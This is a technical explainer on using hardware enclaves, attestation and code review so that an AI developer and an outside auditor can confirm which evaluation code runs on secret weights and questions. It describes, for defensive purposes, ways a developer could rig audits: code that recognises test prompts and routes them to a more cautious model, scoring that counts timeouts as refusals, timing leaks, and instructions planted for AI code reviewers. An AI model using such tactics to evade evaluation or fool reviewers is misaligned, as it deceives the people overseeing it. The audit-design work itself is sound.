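# Verifying That the Agreed Audit Code Is What Runs Inside an Enclave

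## What each side has to check

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and whose memory it encrypts, so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what is inside. Researchers have begun to use enclaves as neutral ground for auditing AI models. The company that built a model and an outside auditor each send confidential material into the enclave, a program runs the audit there, and only the result comes out. If someone has swapped in a different program, the encryption still works, but it now protects a program that could steal the material or falsify the result. Verification means finding out, from outside the machine, which program is running.

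### A single audit

Suppose a developer keeps a trained model's weights secret. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and the inference code, which turns a prompt into an answer, can run the model. An auditor has written a set of questions to test whether the model will help somebody make a chemical weapon, and keeps those secret too. A program called the harness feeds the questions to the model, collects the answers and computes the score.

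Both the auditor and the developer have decent reasons for secrecy. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which reports a pilot with a Google DeepMind model, notes that questions that reach a developer can end up in training data, after which a good score may only show that the model has seen the test. It cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. The developer's weights are an enormous investment and could do damage in the wrong hands.

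None of this matters with an open-weight model, because the auditor can download the weights and run the test on its own computers. With a proprietary model, the auditor normally uses the developer's online interface, so the developer receives every question in plain text. Some evaluators with close ties to a developer get direct access to weights for particular safety work, but Trask and colleagues know of no outsider who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark private.

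So both parties send their secrets to an enclave instead. One of them launches it, perhaps on a rented cloud machine. They send the weights and the questions over encrypted connections, the harness runs and outputs the score, and the party that launched the enclave shuts it down. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the only privilege that party gains over the other is the ability to switch the enclave off.

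### Two separate fears

Each side has to check whether the code could leak its secrets. The auditor's harness could copy the weights to the auditor's server if it has an open network connection. The developer's inference code handles every question, so it could store them all and send them to the developer. Both parties should also plan as if the cloud company that owns the machine wants to see their secrets.

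The other fear is a false score. The developer has the obvious motive. Its inference code could secretly run a more cautious model than the one on sale, or an altered harness could count failures as passes. An auditor might raise the score to please a client or lower it to produce a striking finding. If nothing forces the machine's operator to show what ran, the operator could skip the test and send back invented figures.

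Trask and colleagues call these concerns privacy and veracity. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) had already described much the same pair in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Their "copy problem" is that whoever receives information gains control over its further use, and their "edit problem" is that a recipient cannot tell whether the holder changed the information before passing it on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists the integrity of evaluation data and verifiable audits as separate open problems.

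Leaked weights and incorrect scores are separate problems because fixing one doesn't fix the other. Removing a machine's network connection stops it from leaking anything, but it may still miscount, and a harness that scores correctly could also send the weights to an outsider.

### Why a promise is not a check

Auditors usually protect their questions with a contract, which often includes a promise by the developer not to log them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that such contracts have long kept test prompts confidential. But an auditor cannot confirm that the developer is complying, because the auditor cannot see the developer's servers. Even an honest company can break the promise by accident if a log file ends up in the next training run. The most likely sign would be a higher score for the next model, which a real improvement would also produce.

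Bluemke and colleagues point out that a software licence lets the owner sue over misuse, but does not prevent misuse or guarantee that the owner will learn of it. Handing everything to a neutral third party does not help much either, because another organisation then knows both secrets and somebody has to watch it (they call this the recursive oversight problem).

This became a practical matter in 2026 because outside audits are becoming a legal requirement. Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July, is the first state law to require them of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance.

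The statute does not require auditors to test the model with their own questions, so it creates no direct demand for enclaves. It does show how lawmakers currently protect secrets. The engrossed bill, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets a developer restrict note taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. These rules control what people do, and the audit clause has no equivalent rules to protect an auditor's secrets.

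Other governments have not gone as far. Federal bills that would mandate audits had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, California has decided who may audit AI systems but does not require anyone to be audited, although a governor's order contemplates placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

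The laboratories have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a time. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to the terms quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, as each assessment needs.

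Critics found the OpenAI terms narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. If an employee approaches Apollo's staff without prior approval, the staff must also bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

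An embedded evaluator can learn things that an enclave audit can't reveal, such as what the engineers are worried about. But the evaluator works on the developer's systems, on terms the developer has agreed to, and the public has to trust both the evaluator and the developer. An enclave audit answers a much narrower question, but is meant to require trust only in the chip maker.

### The vocabulary

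A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same hash. A hash can therefore be used to identify a file. The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly that message.

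Enclaves combine the two. The protection of memory is simple enough in outline: as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, an encryption engine scrambles data before storing it in memory and unscrambles it only when a computation needs it. For verification the important part is a secret that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from this secret, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that vouch for the matching public key. When software loads into the enclave, the machine takes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration. The chip then signs the measurements, and the signed statement is an attestation report. (RAND's guide uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which is a different thing.)

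The party that receives a report compares the measurements in it with reference values, the hashes it expects to see. A match is good evidence only if the trusted computing base is sound. That term covers all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the enclave's guarantees, from the chip's microcode up through the operating system to the harness. These components are called trusted because the parties have to rely on them, whether or not they are secure. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave does not remove the need for trust altogether. In their account, a cloud company would need the hardware manufacturer's help to cheat, and a user has to judge whether that is likely.

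*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, names the parties in such an exchange. The attester is the machine whose state is in question, here the enclave. The verifier appraises the attester's report. The endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches that the attester can produce honest evidence, and the reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The relying party acts on the verifier's finding. An audit has two relying parties, since the developer and the auditor must each decide whether to send their data.

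One organisation can hold several of these roles, and how much an audit establishes depends heavily on who holds which. If the developer both builds the program and tells the auditor which hash to expect, the hashes will match, but this shows only that the developer gave the correct hash for its own program. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that with closed code the verifier can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". It is better for the auditor to act as its own verifier and, where it can get the source code, to compute its own reference values.

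### The chain

A textbook puzzle illustrates the whole procedure. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will disclose a bank balance. One of them launches an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and stops. Both read the program and check that the signed hash from the enclave matches the program's hash. They upload their balances only after both have done this.

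An AI audit follows the same order and has six links. It involves far more code, and the parties want to hide some of it from each other.

| Link | What happens | What fails without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed source | Developer and auditor examine the source code that will handle their secrets, and both approve it. | Every later check succeeds, and confirms that a program nobody has examined is running. |
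| Built image | Someone turns the approved source into the file the machine will load, in a way that others can repeat or check. | The running program may differ from the source that the parties read, and its hash will not reveal the difference. |
| Measured launch | During start-up each layer of software hashes the next layer before giving it control. | The operator can start a different program and leave no trace of the change. |
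| Signed report | The chip signs the measurements along with a random number that the checking party has just chosen. | A cheat can type out the expected hashes, or replay an old report from an honest session. |
| Released secrets | Each party compares the report with its reference values and sends its data only if all of them match. | The weights or the questions reach the wrong machine, and no later discovery brings them back. |
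| Result bound to code and model | The enclave signs the score together with hashes of the harness, the questions and the weights. | Someone can present a true score from one model as the score of another. |

The order matters most at the fifth link. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to run a valuable model on a customer's device without letting the customer see it. The manufacturer's server first appraises the device and releases the model, or its decryption key, only if the appraisal succeeds. In an audit, both sides must appraise the enclave before releasing their data. The data must also go only to the machine that produced the report, so in the design of Trask and colleagues the enclave creates a fresh key pair when it starts and puts the public key into the report. Each party then encrypts its data with that key.

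The sixth link is easy to forget because by then the secrets are safe and the score exists. It matters to regulators and customers, who read the score but did not see the evaluation run. They want to know that the developer did not change the evaluation code and which version of the model the auditor tested. Bluemke and colleagues treat these as separate things to prove.

Most of the chain is cryptography, which runs in moments once set up, but the first link is people reading code. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their enclave at less than 5 percent and report that the main bottleneck was human coordination over legal agreements and code review.

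## How developer and auditor agree on the code

Before either side sends anything secret, the developer and the auditor have to agree on which program will handle the weights and the questions, and on what that program may send back out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data the analyst cannot see, has built a procedure for this into its open-source package PySyft. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the package handled the submission, approval and execution of both sides' code in the 2026 audits of a Google DeepMind model.

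### Approval in PySyft

The auditor has to write code for a model it cannot see. If that code expects text and the model returns a list of numbers, the run fails. So each party first publishes a mock, a harmless stand-in for its secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in which each mock had the attributes and interface of the real asset but entirely invented contents. EleutherAI describes the same routine in an audit of a developer's private training data, where the outside evaluator studied mock data, wrote a query in ordinary code and tried it on the mock data first. If the model has a standard interface, the parties can skip the mock and name the interface instead.

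The researcher then submits the code together with policies, which are rules that the system enforces when the code runs. Input policies control which assets the code may use, output policies control what may leave and how often, and runtime policies set the conditions of execution. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes two especially useful examples. One ties the code to a single named asset, so nobody can get a harmless-looking program approved and then run it on a different dataset. The other lets the code run only once. A data owner who wants further restrictions, such as allowing only averages to leave, has to write a custom policy. By default, PySyft relies on people to check for such things by reading the code.

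Each organisation independently reviews the code, policies and execution settings, and can check the enclave's measurements during the review. In the 2024 trial, both then signed all the code that would run, and a shared log let them check every action in the project. The secret assets moved into the enclave only after the final approval.

The later procedure that Trask and colleagues describe changes this order slightly. Both parties check the attestation report, then upload their code and secrets together. They review each other's code while the secrets are already in the enclave, which runs nothing until both have sent their approval. This is convenient, but PySyft must reliably block unapproved code, so it becomes one of the programs that both parties have to trust before they have agreed on anything else.

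In older versions of PySyft, the person who approved submitted code was the only safeguard. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft up to version 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations such as reading files or executing system commands. Once somebody approved the code, it ran inside the server process without proper isolation and could take over the whole server. The entry rates the vulnerability as critical, at 9.8 out of 10. The 2026 pilot used version 0.10, which the entry does not list as affected.

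### What reviewers look for

A reviewer first searches both programs for any code that opens a network connection, and also checks what else is running in the enclave. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave with remote login switched on and its firewall off, where an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip had signed its hash.

A program can also leak data without a connection of its own, by leaving it where another program will pick it up. Inference code might write the questions to a log file, to a shared disk or into an error message that goes back to the developer when the run appears to crash. The reviewer therefore has to follow every write to its destination, which is tedious in a large program but easier if the two parties' programs are kept separate.

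Leaks through timing are harder to spot. The machine's operator cannot read the enclave's memory but can see when the processor is busy and when encrypted packets leave. Suppose the inference code delays an answer by a hundredth of a second to signal a 1 and sends it without delay to signal a 0. A thousand questions then give the operator up to a thousand bits, which is far too few for the text of the questions but could reveal which hazards the auditor is testing. Response times vary anyway, so the delay would not look odd from outside, and someone reading the source code might take it for a pause to let the GPU catch up.

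To find code that could produce a false score, the auditor looks for branches that depend on the input. Code that inspects a prompt and then picks a different system prompt or set of weights may be an ordinary safety filter that also runs in the commercial product, or it may be there to recognise the test. Because the two can look identical, the auditor has to ask whether the version customers use has the same branch.

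The scoring code needs the same attention, and the suspicious lines often look routine. For example, if the harness counts answers that it can't parse or that arrive too late as refusals, a model that often times out gets an excellent safety score.

### How often review catches deliberate deception

Most code review looks for mistakes, but here the code's author may be trying to fool the reviewer, and some programmers are good at this. The Underhanded C Contest used to invite programmers to write short, clean-looking programs that secretly misbehaved. In 2015 the organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, asked for a function that compares a radiation measurement from a supposed warhead with a reference, but secretly accepts a fake. Linus Åkesson won with a program in which one file stored the measurements as 8-byte numbers and another read the same bytes as 4-byte numbers.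 A reviewer could easily miss this mismatch or take it for a mistake.

Human reviewers miss many flaws even when nobody is hiding them. In one experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. Telling reviewers what to look for helps. *Less is More* (2022) randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups, and those told to focus on security were at least eight times more likely to find the vulnerabilities. Giving them a security checklist as well made no further difference. The people who read the harness for an audit should therefore know that they are looking for a leak or a rigged score, not doing a general quality review.

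Language models now do much of this reading, and there is better data on how well they do it. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) planted 208 attacks in ten real software projects, confirmed with a working exploit that each one succeeded, and gave them to six combinations of reviewing tool and model. The reviewers caught between 42 and 79 percent of the attacks when each was submitted as one proposed change. Splitting an attack into several changes did not help the attacker, and detection rose by up to five percentage points. Hiding each piece inside a genuine improvement, with a description that plausibly covered both, lowered detection by 10 to 18 points.

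Giving the reviewer more changes at once reduced detection much more. When the researchers mixed an attack with 24 harmless changes and presented them all together, detection fell to between 16 and 22 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent when the same tools reviewed the changes one at a time. An auditor who receives a developer's entire inference code in a single delivery faces a similar difficulty. The auditor would probably do better to ask for the code in small pieces, each with its own explanation, and review each piece separately.

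One attack that the AI reviewer missed in this experiment weakened a "trust this browser" feature so that a stolen cookie kept working after the user reset the password. The reviewer described both harmful edits correctly but decided that they were deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience. An auditor's staff could easily make the same mistake with a branch that the developer has labelled as a safety filter.

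These figures come mostly from small or mid-sized models, and from web applications rather than inference code. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. But *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should replace human inspection altogether, raises worries that apply to models of any size. A model may silently approve code it is unsure about, where a human would usually express doubt. If the same family of models wrote the code and reviews it, both may have the same blind spots. A hostile author can also put instructions to the AI reviewer in the code, and no complete defence against this exists.

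It is useful to run the code as well as read it. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for odd behaviour. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tested a fuzzing tool called Lily on 63 backdoored changes and releases, some real and some synthetic. Lily caught the backdoor in 90 percent of runs on individual changes and 83 percent of runs on full releases, and it found every backdoor at least once in 20 runs. On one program, it succeeded in only 39 percent of runs on releases, and the researchers attribute such low rates to old, preliminary test set-ups. I expect a backdoor triggered by one secret phrase would be even harder to find, but these figures do not establish that.

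Code review alone can't guarantee security against a skilled and determined author. If two reviewers each caught 79 percent of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only about 4 percent would get past both. But their misses are probably related, since an attack disguised well enough to fool one reviewer is more likely to fool the other. Review works better as a deterrent, because a company that signs its code and sends it to an auditor leaves evidence with its name on it, which the auditor can re-examine years later with better tools.

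### Code that one side keeps secret

All this assumes that both sides can read all the code. But the inference code may reveal how the model is built, and the auditor's code may reveal how the auditor grades. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation with full transparency requires sharing all the deployment code, often including proprietary libraries, which limits where it can be used. The paper suggests that a public model could check the hidden parts, which would give the other side a "soft guarantee".

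Trask and colleagues propose a stricter method, in which a party may black out part of its code only if the hidden part calls only functions on an allowlist, an agreed list of permitted operations. This is possible because any secret program is built from smaller functions, and ultimately from operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden part inside the enclave, where it has access to the full code. The other party receives the redacted code and confirmation that the hidden lines call only functions on the list.

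Restricting the hidden code to a list of permitted operations protects against leaks, within limits. If no permitted operation can send data out, or put it somewhere from which it will later go out, then no sequence of permitted operations can do so either. The reviewer doesn't need to know what the hidden code computes. PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, has a function for loading saved models that in its older default mode could execute code contained in the file. A list that allowed everything in PyTorch would therefore be useless, so somebody has to approve the entries one by one. The check must also stop the hidden code from reaching unlisted functions indirectly, for instance by assembling a command as text and then executing it. Even then, data could leak through the agreed output that the hidden code returns to the visible code, or through the time the hidden code takes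 to run.

An allowlist supports confidence in privacy but not in the veracity of the score, although Trask and colleagues write that redaction leaves each side able to be confident of both. The list can exclude the kind of operation needed to send data out, but computing a wrong score requires the same operations as computing the right one. Multiplication is harmless in itself, yet multiplying the failure rate by 0.9 falsifies the result. A hidden function can also use a harmless comparison of two arrays to recognise test questions and route them to a second, more cautious set of weights.

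The parties should redact as little as possible of the code that takes a question and produces a score. The developer has the least reason to keep the scoring code secret, because it can be a few hundred plain lines. The code that runs the model is more difficult, because even if a hash shows the auditor that the correct weights file entered the enclave, the auditor can't tell from redacted code whether the program used those weights in the ordinary way. In the Gemini pilot, the auditor accepted that some of the proprietary code was neither inspected nor covered by the allowlist.

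### How much an output can carry

However good the review is, an audit has to release some output from the enclave. The parties can limit the damage from code they have misjudged by limiting the size of that output.

The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes. A three-digit score has 1,000 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is 9.97). A 10-megabyte transcript carries up to 80 million bits, or 0.25 percent of the size of the weights.

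| What leaves the enclave | Bits, at most | Releases needed to carry all the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yes or no | 1 | 32 billion |
| A score with three digits | about 10 | 3.2 billion |
| Pass or fail for each of 1,000 questions | 1,000 | 32 million |
| A transcript of 10 megabytes | 80 million | 400 |

The last row is an upper limit, because a transcript full of arbitrary bits would look like gibberish. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English prose carries roughly one bit per character. At that rate, a transcript that reads like normal answers could hide about 10 million bits, and smuggling out the model would take about 3,200 such transcripts. A trillion-parameter model at the same precision would take 50,000 transcripts even if they were gibberish. A limit on the number of runs, like PySyft's single-use policy, therefore helps prevent this kind of leak.

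These numbers are reassuring about the weights as a whole but much less so about small secrets such as encryption keys, which may have only 256 bits. Someone who recorded the encrypted weights on their way into the enclave could decrypt the entire model if hostile code then leaked the key for that connection, and 26 three-digit scores would be enough to leak it. No practical limit on output size would prevent this, so the reviewers have to make sure that the code that writes the output can't access the keys.

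The auditor's secret is also small. A thousand questions of 500 characters each take up half a megabyte, so a 10-megabyte transcript could hold them twenty times over. The developer should therefore not receive the transcript. Google did not receive it in the Gemini pilots. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, and OpenMined adds that the responses were also hidden from Google.

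The safest design releases almost no information. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a regulator who wants to know whether a company mishandles personal data. The regulator and the company agree in advance on a model, a prompt and an output of either "YES" or "NO", and a separate enclave can enforce the restriction. A safety auditor usually needs to see more, because an auditor who sees only a score can't tell a dangerous answer from a confident but useless one, or notice when the grading has gone wrong. In the Gemini pilot, staff of the auditing organisation AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and judged the answers themselves.

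I think auditors who need full transcripts should give up the secrecy of their harness in return. An allowlist does not protect the developer when hidden code can write ten megabytes of output, because the code can send information out in the transcript. If the developer can read the harness and see that it passes the model's answers through unchanged, the size of the transcript matters much less. The parties can also agree that the model always picks the most probable next word, which removes the random choices in which a program might hide a message. The drawback is that customers may be using the model with different settings.

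Another compromise is to grade inside the enclave and release the score with a small random sample of answers for a person to check, but the sample will probably miss rare failures.

Some auditors want to look inside the model, which makes it harder to stay under any limit on how much data leaves the enclave. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that lets an auditor record activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes, while controls restrict and monitor what leaves. A typical 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers for every token, or word fragment. At 16 bits per number, that is about 260 kilobytes per token, so exporting all of them would use up a 10-megabyte allowance after 38 tokens. Activations also reveal more about the model's weights than its written output does. Someone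 who has the exact inputs and outputs of one simple layer for enough different tokens can solve for its weights with school algebra. It makes more sense to analyse the activations in the enclave and export only the findings.

### The precedent of warhead inspections

Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Under a disarmament treaty, an inspector might want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead before the host country dismantles it. A radiation detector could confirm this, but a detailed reading would also reveal how the host builds its weapons. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The host must be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the light is correct.

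Developer and auditor can agree on the code partly by designing it together. The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, jointly developed an information barrier in a project that began in 2007. If the host alone built the device, the inspector would suspect that it always indicates a pass, and the host would never let an inspector's own electronics near a warhead. With a shared design, both know what every part is for.

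A shared design does not prove that the actual device follows it. The host won't let the inspector take the device away after the measurement, because it may still contain secret data. So the host supplies several supposedly identical units beforehand, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dissect. If there are ten units and the inspector dissects the other nine, a host who has rigged only one succeeds only if the inspector happens to pick it for the measurement, which is a one in ten chance. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspector will dissect at least one of them. This assumes that dissection would reveal the tampering.

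That assumption is hard to defend for modern chips, so Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II (*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Its designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspections, so they are unlikely to have planted a back door for that purpose. The chip also has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough to examine under a microscope and compare with the known layout.

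Enclaves improve on one part of this scheme. An auditor can take as long as needed to inspect a copy of the program and confirm by its hash that it matches the one in the machine, without any random selection. Joint design is also still possible for at least the harness, which the parties could write together instead of exchanging finished programs. But neither party can take apart and check a chip like the NVIDIA H100, the GPU in the Gemini pilot, which has 80 billion transistors. They have to accept the hardware largely on trust, and can apply Kütt and Glaser's preference for simplicity only to the software that runs on it.

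## Keeping the trusted code small

The auditor and the developer must largely trust the chip, but they can choose how much software to run on it, and that choice determines whether code review is meaningful. A careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour can finish 40,000 lines in a little over three weeks, which is practical for an audit. A million lines would take more than a year and a half, and the software would have changed by then. A team could divide the work, but a flaw like Åkesson's, where two files gave different sizes for the same number, is easy to miss when different people read the two files.

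An ordinary enclave also doesn't protect the programs inside it from each other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that a flaw in any software running in the enclave endangers the whole enclave, and gives the Linux kernel, Docker and PyTorch as examples. Even if the parties agree on a flawless harness, a flaw in a library that neither of them wrote could expose their secrets.

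### The layers of an audit

The table shows what typically runs when an auditor tests a large model on a GPU. The counts for Coreboot and Linux come from *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024). The Arm figure follows from a percentage in *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026). A dash means no count is given.

| Layer | Source code | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor microcode and security firmware | Microcode closed, some firmware open | roughly 50,000 lines for Arm's open monitor |
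| Guest firmware, which starts the virtual machine | Open versions exist | 200,000 lines for Coreboot, a comparable minimal BIOS |
| Guest kernel | Open (Linux) | millions of lines |
| Container runtime, such as Docker | Open | — |
| Python | Open | — |
| GPU driver and libraries | Partly open; many CUDA libraries closed | — |
| Inference engine | Public engines open, a developer's own usually closed | — |
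| Harness | The auditor decides | a few hundred lines for simple scoring |

Some kernels are far smaller than Linux. The microkernel seL4 has tens of thousands of lines of code, according to *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, whereas Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have millions because each includes an entire Linux kernel. The upper layers are harder to measure, partly because NVIDIA distributes many of its CUDA libraries only as compiled files. Neither party can review these libraries or the closed firmware on the GPU. The harness, which the parties probably argue about most, may be the smallest item in the table.

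### Process, virtual machine or minimal guest

Intel's SGX, the older design, protects a single process and treats the operating system around it as hostile. Ordinary programs rely on the operating system to open files and send data, so engineers often add a library operating system such as Gramine, which provides these services inside the enclave with much less code. This removes the full kernel from the trusted base, but not the significant amount of microcode that SGX relies on.

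Keeping the trusted code small means more work for whoever adapts the program, who must identify every file it uses and handle the special steps for entering and leaving the enclave. Memory was a bigger obstacle for AI. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) explains that resource limits, especially on memory, made machine learning difficult in process enclaves, and that protected virtual machines helped to overcome them.

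AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so users don't have to trust the cloud company's operating system or hypervisor, but they do have to trust everything in the guest. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that TDX was considerably easier to use than SGX for complex workloads because it could run DeepSpeed, a framework for distributed AI, on ordinary Ubuntu, but users then have to trust all of Ubuntu and its services. An earlier study, *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024), describes the same tradeoff and adds that virtual machines make it easier to support accelerators and to spread a model over several machines. Speed is not a decisive reason to choose either approach, since both studies found that a virtual machine can slow a program down about as much as SGX does.

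For a large model, the need for a GPU usually determines the choice of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model in an enclave without a GPU and got 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. At those speeds, a thousand answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days in the enclave and 41 minutes on the GPU. A frontier model would be much slower, if it fitted in memory. SEV-SNP and TDX machines can connect to GPUs that have their own protection, such as the H100, but the guest then also needs NVIDIA's driver and libraries.

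A minimal guest keeps the protected virtual machine but discards most of the operating system. Gramine-TDX runs a library operating system inside the virtual machine and passes file and network operations to the host. A unikernel combines one program with only the operating-system functions it needs. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that unikernels and hardened minimal images shrink the guest but reduce compatibility. This is a serious drawback for a GPU audit because NVIDIA's driver relies on a full kernel, so a minimal guest will probably be a cut-down Linux.

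Engineers can also keep Linux but stop trusting it. SEV-SNP has privilege levels inside the virtual machine, and a small monitor at the highest level can shield an application from the guest kernel below. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, uses such a design because a standard kernel makes the trusted base very large and a full operating system could create and run new code after launch. This works only if the monitor is sound. The application itself also remains in the trusted base.

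### Cutting down a Linux guest

A Linux guest can run without a command shell, remote login or a package manager. Removing them leaves administrators no easy way in and gives an attacker who breaks into the inference engine fewer tools. If the file system is read-only, programs can't replace its approved files while the audit runs. Temporary files can go in memory, where they disappear at shutdown.

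Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting with an empty container image and adding only what the program needs. Starting with a standard distribution and deleting things tends to leave behind packages that nobody deliberately chose. The parties also have to fix the exact version of every dependency, because a harness that downloads the newest release of a library when it starts is no longer the program they reviewed.

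In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave can reach the outside world only through one predefined tunnel to the host. They warn that the list of permitted destinations may be too broad or out of date. Having fewer connections also makes the enclave harder to attack from outside, because a hostile host can send malformed data to any network client in the enclave to try to exploit a bug in how the client reads replies. An audit needs connections to bring in the secrets, but afterwards it only needs to send out the agreed result.

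The parties can avoid repeated reviews by using a generic loader, a program that accepts many different models as data. This works only if model files can't carry code. Files for PyTorch's older loading function, which used Python's pickle format, could carry it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites vulnerabilities in loading with pickle. A format that stores only numbers and their layout avoids the problem.

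Inference and scoring should be separate programs. The inference engine then only receives a question and returns an answer, so it doesn't need access to the marking scheme or the score. Someone can read a simple scoring program in an hour or two. But the split achieves little unless something enforces it, because programs running under the same user account can probably open each other's files.

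Schnabl and colleagues use a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. The audit code runs against the model inside it and returns a single aggregated result. The sandbox prevents malicious code in either the audit or the model from interfering with the software that computes the hashes and requests the signed report. As they describe it, the audit code and the model share one sandbox, so the sandbox alone does not keep the auditor's code away from the developer's weights.

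### The two-way confidential virtual machine

In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) put each party's program in its own sandbox inside a virtual machine. SEV-SNP keeps the host out of the virtual machine. The programs run as WebAssembly, a portable format originally designed for web browsers. Each WebAssembly component has its own memory and can call only the outside functions that the runtime gives it.

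A file called the Commitment Manifest names the participants and the components each will supply, and specifies how the components connect. It also sets which data each component may read, which outputs it may produce, and who may collect those outputs.

One participant sends the agreed manifest to a program called the attestation agent, which accepts it and refuses any later replacement. As in the design of Trask and colleagues, the agent creates a key pair, and the attestation report covers the public key. The agent signs the manifest with the private key, so before uploading anything, each participant can check that the expected agent has locked the agreed manifest.

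The agent holds each program in quarantine and checks which outside functions it requests. It discards any program that requests network access the manifest doesn't grant. The agent then joins the accepted programs, runs them, and releases each output only to the participant named in the manifest.

For an AI audit, the manifest could give the weights only to the developer's inference component and the questions only to the auditor's harness. The two components could exchange questions and answers, but only the harness could write a result. The inference component would then have nowhere to save the questions, and the harness could not open the weights.

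The prototype isn't ready for use in an audit. WebAssembly currently lets only one component in a combined program hold a given interface, such as access to files, but in an audit both the weights and the questions would normally be files. Thijsman and colleagues point to a tool that works around this restriction and expect a coming version of the standard to remove it. The prototype also doesn't verify who is uploading or encrypt communication between the participants and the agent.

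The trusted base is also still large. Participants don't have to trust each other's programs to keep data inside the permitted channels, but they do have to trust the agent, the WebAssembly runtime and the guest. In the prototype, the agent is a Python program and the guest is a standard Ubuntu installation. The design could work with a smaller guest, which would reduce the amount of trusted code.

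Thijsman and colleagues measured each layer of protection separately and then together. The table gives the extra running time compared with an ordinary program in an unprotected virtual machine.

| Workload | WebAssembly only | SEV-SNP only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 5.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 12.1% | 20.4% | 14.4% |
| Looking up scattered database rows | about 100% | about 3% | about 100% |

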